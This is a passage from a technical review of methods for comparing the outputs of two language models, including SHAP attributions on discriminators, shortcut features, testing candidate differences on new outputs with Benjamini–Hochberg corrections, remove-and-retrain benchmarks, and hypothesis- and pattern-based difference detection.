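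SHAP was more useful for finding a specific feature that might be a shortcut, in this case paragraph count. The human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it misclassified as AI had a median of one, the same as the correctly classified AI texts. Pudasaini and colleagues call paragraph count a formatting artefact. They counted every non-empty line as a paragraph, and the correctly classified human texts averaged about 17 words per "paragraph", so many of these may have been list items or lines broken by the software that collected the text. SHAP can't show whether people write more paragraphs or whether the difference comes from how the files were stored.

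Morloher and colleagues applied SHAP to the words themselves. They trained one detector, based on the language encoder RoBERTa, on a varied collection of human and AI-written texts. They then tested it on 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 articles that three language models had written from the same headlines. Its accuracy was only 61%, although labelling everything as AI-written would have given 75%. But its AUC was 0.995, so it separated the two groups very well and failed mainly because its cutoff was wrong for these texts. Low accuracy in a new domain therefore doesn't prove that a detector relies on a shortcut. Another version, trained on questions and answers, failed more seriously, with an AUC of 0.806 and 43% of the human articles flagged as AI-written.

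For the detector version with the high AUC, Morloher and colleagues combined SHAP values over 50 AI-written articles that it had classified correctly. Words such as "If", "interested" and "questions" had the highest values, which they trace to closing lines that invite readers to get in touch. They describe this as a habit of models trained to be helpful. But they had told the models to write as a community reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news, a mismatch they list among their limitations. The prompt may have produced many of these invitations. The SHAP values can't show whether the models would use these words as often with another prompt.

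### When an attribution exposes a shortcut

A stock phrase is the easiest shortcut to expose, because a word-level attribution can highlight it and a reader will recognise it. A compression artefact also changes particular pixels, but a reader who sees a saliency map lit up all over the picture may not think of compression. Attribution maps also did poorly on the planted blurred backgrounds. In the image studies, Grommelt and colleagues instead found shortcuts by comparing file formats, and Saleknia and Sabokrou by comparing image sizes. Both teams then changed the images to see how the classifier reacted.

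Some differences between models, such as answer length, can't be traced to particular words. The examples that follow are based on how the methods work, not on experiments. Suppose a discriminator uses only length, and its logit is n/50 − 4 for an answer of n words. An answer of 300 words has a logit of 2, and an empty one has a logit of −4. If SHAP represents absence by deleting words, it divides the difference of 6 equally among the 300 words, so each gets 0.02. The analyst sees 300 faintly highlighted words and no sign that length is the reason. If SHAP replaces words with a mask instead, the number of words never changes, so every word gets zero.

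Word order causes a different problem. Suppose the logit is 1 if an answer gives its recommendation before its reasons, −1 if it gives the reasons first, and 0 if either part is missing. SHAP with deletion gives each part 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. This shows that both parts matter, but the scores would look the same if only the presence of both parts mattered, not their order. The scores also cancel when averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of answer. Likewise, Bastings and colleagues let the order of two planted words set the label, and even a method that ranked both words highest could not reveal that order was the clue.

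The discriminator can also rely on a word's absence, which an attribution over words can't highlight. If one model often writes "certainly" and the other never does, the discriminator may assign an answer to the second model because it lacks that word. The attribution for that answer can only give credit to the words that are present. The analyst can still find "certainly" in the first model's answers, so it helps to examine attributions for both models.

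The same difficulty arises with properties of a whole text, such as formality. RoBERTa flagged 17% of the human-written Wikipedia introductions that Morloher and colleagues gave it. In one of them, "John", "original" and "an" were among the words that pushed it towards "AI-written", each with a SHAP value of 0.0149. Morloher and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector associates formal, factual writing with AI. They may be right, but "an" is not an especially formal word, and they did not measure formality directly.

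Analysts can partly avoid this problem by giving the discriminator features of the whole text. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues include the number of tokens, so length gets its own SHAP value. This only works for features that someone has thought to include, and other features can still reflect length. The compression measure in Pudasaini and colleagues' study, for example, depends partly on length because short texts contain less repetition to compress. A high SHAP value for that measure could therefore mean that one source's texts are more repetitive or just longer.

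## Checking a named difference on new outputs

If SHAP shows that a discriminator relies on the word "certainly", one of the two models may use that word more often than the other. An analyst can test this without the discriminator by counting the word in new answers from both models. A clear difference in the counts confirms that the models differ in this way, even if the attribution method is flawed.

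### From an attribution to a tested claim

The analyst first has to state the difference precisely enough to measure it. "The first model uses 'certainly' more" could mean that more of its answers contain the word, that the word makes up a larger share of its text, or that more of its answers open with it. If one model produces longer answers, more of them may contain "certainly" even though the word is no more frequent in its text.

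The analyst then sends the same new prompts to both models, with the same settings. Counting words in the discriminator's training data would not be a fair test, because some differences in that data are due to chance. If "certainly" was more common in the first model's answers there only by chance, the discriminator may still have learned to use it. The attribution would then highlight the word, and counting it in the same answers would show the same chance difference. Held-out answers have the same problem if the analyst used them to pick the most striking words.

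Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took this precaution when measuring how further training changes a model's behaviour. He chose the two behaviours that changed most clearly among the seven in a preliminary run. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from those questions.

A program can count how often a word or a table appears. For a property such as a cautious tone, a person or a language model has to judge each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

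Testing many claims produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 false claims independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of claims. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

k-th p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/m,

and accepts the first k claims. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted claims will be false on average. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, it accepts three claims, while Bonferroni accepts one and no correction accepts four.

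Kaplan recommends other checks taken from laboratory measurement. Comparing two samples from the same model shows how large a difference chance alone produces. Training copies of a model on known amounts of harmful advice shows how small a change the procedure can detect. When the procedure finds no difference, the analyst should report how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan also asked each question in six wordings and treated the question as the independent unit, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be similar.

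Even a careful test's result applies only to the settings used. Kaplan took a Qwen model that can reason before answering and trained it on medical advice, up to three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When reasoning was switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

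### A worked example

The models and numbers in this example are invented. A discriminator tells two chat models' answers apart with 95% accuracy, and SHAP ranks the word "certainly" first. The analyst claims that more of the first model's answers than the second's contain it.

The analyst sends 1,000 new prompts to both models and keeps one answer per prompt from each. "Certainly" appears in 180 of the first model's answers (18%) and 30 of the second's (3%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 12.4 to 17.6 points. It would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing thousands of claims. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but the models answered the same prompts, so the analyst could instead use McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where exactly one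 model used the word.

The difference is real, but it is harder to say how much of the discriminator's success it explains. A rule that assigns every answer with "certainly" to the first model and every other answer to the second would be right about 18% of the first model's answers and 97% of the second's, for an average of 57.5%. That is 7.5 points better than guessing, compared with 45 points for the discriminator. But when the analyst deletes "certainly" from all the answers and trains a new discriminator, accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%.

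The two figures differ because other features carry much of the same information as the word. Adding the word gains 7.5 points for a discriminator with no other features, but 1 point for one that already has all the others. Most answers containing "certainly" presumably also contain other signs of the first model, such as its headings or another stock phrase, so the new discriminator still recognises them. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in chat models, which could be identified fairly well from formatting alone, although removing the formatting reduced accuracy only slightly.

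The opposite can happen too. The suppressor variable in the earlier two-feature example gave 50% accuracy alone, yet removing it cost 10 points. It therefore helps to report both figures:

| Accuracy with the feature alone | Accuracy lost by removal and retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Large | The feature differs, and little else carries its information |
| Above 50% | Small | The feature differs, but other features carry the same information |
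| About 50% | Large | The feature is a suppressor or part of an interaction |
| About 50% | None | The feature adds nothing for this type of discriminator |

When several features carry the same information, there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them, so neither figure is the true share of the difference that "certainly" explains.

### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

Removal and retraining can also test attribution methods. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier and used each method to rank the pixels of every image. In both the training and test images, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90%, then trained a new network from scratch. If its accuracy fell sharply, the method had found pixels that mattered.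 They repeated the training five times for each method and level, and removed random pixels as a control.

The original network was 76.7% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from the images, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the damaged images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the original network a kind of image it had never seen.

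Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level on three image collections. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did much better than random removal.

However, part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from the shape of what they removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a picture stays recognisable when scattered pixels are removed, but removing a solid patch can hide a whole object. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% when a random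 rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice of pixels used the classifier. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also give a small example of how a ranking can score well without describing the classifier. Each input consists of two independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. A ranking that always puts the first flip on top gets a perfect score, even if it does not depend on the classifier. That would be a serious fault in an explanation of the classifier, but it matters less to someone comparing two models, who wants to know which features carry information about the source of an output.

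Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every feature carrying the same information is removed, so they remove pixels in increasing amounts. An analyst can do the same with text by deleting "certainly", then all stock phrases, then formatting. If accuracy falls sharply at one step, the features deleted so far carried information that the remaining features lack.

### Testing differences stated in words

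Some differences involve no particular word. Pope and colleagues developed a procedure that states differences as sentences and tests them on held-out answers, without training a discriminator or computing attributions. They group related prompts, and for each group a language model reads typically 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model, the judge, receives the hypothesis and one held-out answer at a time, with the source hidden. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.

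If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers will get different scores. Pope and colleagues check this with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%. They also report the AUC on held-out answers from the same group of prompts and on answers from other groups. If a hypothesis works only in its own group, the difference it describes depends on the topic.

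The first test of the procedure used a known difference. It compared a Gemini model with a copy instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, using prompts written to bring out the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94 within their own group and 0.88 in other groups. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, but only 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that did so, according to another language model whose judgements agreed well with people's.

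About a third of the hypotheses passed without naming the change that Pope and colleagues had made. These hypotheses still had a mean AUC of 0.90, and most described related but vaguer traits. A pass shows that a description helps tell the models apart, but a better description may exist.

Pope and colleagues then compared three Llama models with modified versions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed for each set of prompts, averaged over three runs.

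| Modification | Personality and values | People and other entities | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 0.7 of 15 |

The edited model often digressed into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, which is consistent with one of the edits being about Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional test that recorded only yes-or-no answers to statements about personality and values showed almost no change. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter gave less complete and less accurate answers about people and other entities, though the effect was small (mean AUC 0.59).

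No hypothesis about personality and values was accepted for the unlearned model, which suggests that the procedure doesn't produce differences whenever someone looks for them. Comparing two samples from one model, as Kaplan does, would be a cleaner test, because the two Llama models did differ and the procedure could have missed a real difference.

A hypothesis can also pass when only part of it is true, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge. One accepted hypothesis said the original Llama model adds narrative asides, makes sweeping or contradictory claims and sometimes endorses problematic statements. The judge might have relied on just one of these habits. Pope and colleagues also summarise the accepted hypotheses as shorter, more readable themes, but they do not test the themes. An analyst could split a hypothesis into separate claims and test each on new answers, correcting for the larger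 number of tests.

### Token patterns

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang et al., 2025) introduced Spotlight, a method that describes differences as sets of tokens that occur together more often in one group of texts than in the other. For example, the pattern {hope, email, finds, well} points to a formal greeting. A pattern needs no further interpretation before testing, because anyone can count the texts that contain it. Patterns can also reveal some interactions between features. In the earlier example, one model never combined bold text with bullet points. Neither feature differed by itself, but a pattern containing both would occur only in the other model's answers.

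Hedderich and colleagues built three benchmarks by randomly splitting texts from one prompt into two halves and changing one or both by fixed rules. They compared several ways of finding patterns and chose Premise, which uses data compression to select patterns that don't repeat each other.

In the first benchmark, half of the stories in one group were about male doctors, compared with 60% to 90% in the other. Premise missed the difference at 60% but found it at all higher levels. At 80%, it failed with 10 stories per group but succeeded with 50. The second benchmark replaced formal phrases in emails with informal ones. Premise had an F1 score of 0.37, mainly because it often found only part of a phrase. The other methods tested scored 0. When partial matches counted, 90% of Premise's patterns were right and it found 70% of the changes. The third benchmark replaced positive adjectives in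 film reviews with negative ones. Premise found the common words but missed many of the less common ones, so finding no differences is weak evidence that two models are alike.

Spotlight then found differences in real outputs that nobody had planted. Hedderich and colleagues asked a Llama model for stories about a doctor, and 73% of the doctors were women. When they named the doctor Smith, the pattern {He, he} appeared, and a check of the stories showed that 99% of the doctors were men. After an upgrade from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, over 60% of the stories mentioned oatmeal at breakfast.

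The study also tested whether seeing a pattern helps people notice differences between texts. Fifty participants compared two groups of 10 short texts, sometimes with a pattern to guide them. Without one, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that farms in Kansas and Kenya grew different crops. In the farm texts, 54% of participants also reported differences that were not systematic. Showing the pattern raised the success rate, especially for the crops. However, every pattern shown was correct, so the study didn't test whether people would reject a false one. The high rate of mistaken reports is a good reason to count how often a difference appears before believing a description based on a few answers.

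### Comparisons designed for whole datasets

Babbar and colleagues object to using attribution methods for this purpose at all. They argue that nobody can combine thousands of explanations of single predictions into one consistent account of how two datasets differ.

Their comparison of feature importances across decision trees suits tables, so their toolbox has other methods for other kinds of data. For images and recordings, it finds prototypes, which are typical examples, and compares how common similar items are in each dataset. It might show that one dataset has fewer images like a certain prototype. For text, a language model proposes readable attributes, and the analyst compares the datasets on those attributes.

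The objection is partly right, since averaging SHAP values can hide rare features and cancel effects that depend on context. But the contrast is smaller than Babbar and colleagues suggest. One of their methods learns prototypes using each item's source dataset as its only label. This is close to training a discriminator, but of a type whose parts people can inspect. Friedman preferred decision trees to neural networks for a similar reason.

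Jitkrittum and colleagues' test, which supplied the data for the first attempts to interpret a C2ST, builds the explanation into the test statistic. The analyst chooses a point v, called a test location, and a measure of similarity k(x, v) that is near 1 when x is close to v and near 0 when it is far away. With n outputs from each model, the analyst pairs them arbitrarily and computes

zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v)

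for each pair. If P = Q, the average of z should be near zero. The test statistic is

λ = n × (average of z)² / (variance of z),

and the analyst rejects P = Q at the 5% level when λ exceeds 3.84. Jitkrittum and colleagues use half the data to find the location that makes λ as large as possible and the other half for the test. The location therefore comes with its own check on held-out data. If v is a picture of a face, a significant result means that one sample contains more faces like it, or more closely resembling it.

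The interpretation becomes less direct with several locations. The statistic is then

λ = n × z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ z̄,

where z̄ lists the average differences and S is their covariance matrix across pairs. Because S⁻¹ corrects for correlation, a location can increase λ by cancelling noise at another, just as a suppressor variable helps a discriminator. For example, if the differences at two locations have a correlation of 0.8 and only the first has a nonzero mean, adding the second makes the population value of λ about 2.8 times as large. An analyst who wants to claim that the samples differ at a particular location should test that location separately.

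With text, a location is usually a list of word counts or an embedding, so a person may need to read the nearest outputs to understand it. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) extends the approach by adapting test locations to measure how a treatment changes a whole distribution of outcomes.

### Explaining a change instead of comparing explanations

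Even a confirmed difference may not explain why a model changed. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of the updated model alone can't show which parts are new. Comparing it with an explanation of the model before the update can show what is new, but not whether it caused the change in behaviour or whether this update was responsible.

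One proposal is for researchers to start with a measured change in behaviour and explain that. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% afterwards. A good explanation should still hold when the prompts are reworded, and it should predict what happens when someone intervenes on the supposed cause. The test should also include a placebo update to rule out ordinary drift.

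Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate this with a small Qwen model trained further on harmful medical advice. For one prompt, integrated gradients gave "mild" and "headache" more weight in the retrained model than in the original. Because this is only a correlation, they also compared the models' internal representations, which differed most in the third-to-last layer. When they copied the original model's representations into that layer of the retrained model, its answers became more like the original's. The illustration used only 15 prompts, and greater similarity to the original's answers is weaker evidence than a measured increase in safe advice.

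A discriminator learns from both models' outputs, so it addresses the difference from the start, and their criticism of separate explanations doesn't directly apply to it. Their demand for causes still applies, because the discriminator's attributions can suggest that the retrained model calls symptoms "mild" more often, and counting can confirm it, but neither shows what in the training caused this. A placebo, such as a copy trained for equally long on sound medical advice, would help identify the cause. Suzuki and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can also produce distinguishable text.

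Someone auditing a closed commercial model usually can't run these experiments and may not need to. Knowing that the updated model recommends urgent help far less often can be enough to decide whether the update is safe to use.

### Attributions as a cheap source of hypotheses

Ciaperoni and colleagues accept that attributions can contribute to a comparison, for instance by showing which inputs gain or lose influence as behaviour changes. A stronger argument for using attributions is that a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it turns out to be wrong. If a word that SHAP highlights is a suppressor, counting it in new outputs will show no difference, and the analyst will have lost little. Training a discriminator and computing attributions can produce a ranked list of candidate words without anyone reading the answers. In Pope and colleagues' procedure, generating and testing a hypothesis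 costs only about nine cents.

An analyst looking for differences in single words could count every word without training a classifier. Testing 20,000 words with Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value below 0.0000025, compared with 0.005 for testing ten words from an attribution list. To detect the same difference with 80% power, the analyst would need about 2.3 times as many outputs for the 20,000 words as for the ten. The attribution list saves some data, but only if it includes the words that differ. It may be more useful when a word matters only in certain contexts, because the analyst can see where the word's attribution is high and then count how often it appears in those contexts in new outputs.

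Testing a hypothesis on new outputs can show that it is false, but it can't reveal differences that the attributions missed, such as a difference in length or one masked by a shortcut feature. One way to find more differences is to delete the confirmed features from all outputs, train a new discriminator and compute attributions again. In the "certainly" example, the new discriminator would still be 94% accurate, so nearly all of what distinguishes the two models would still be unidentified.
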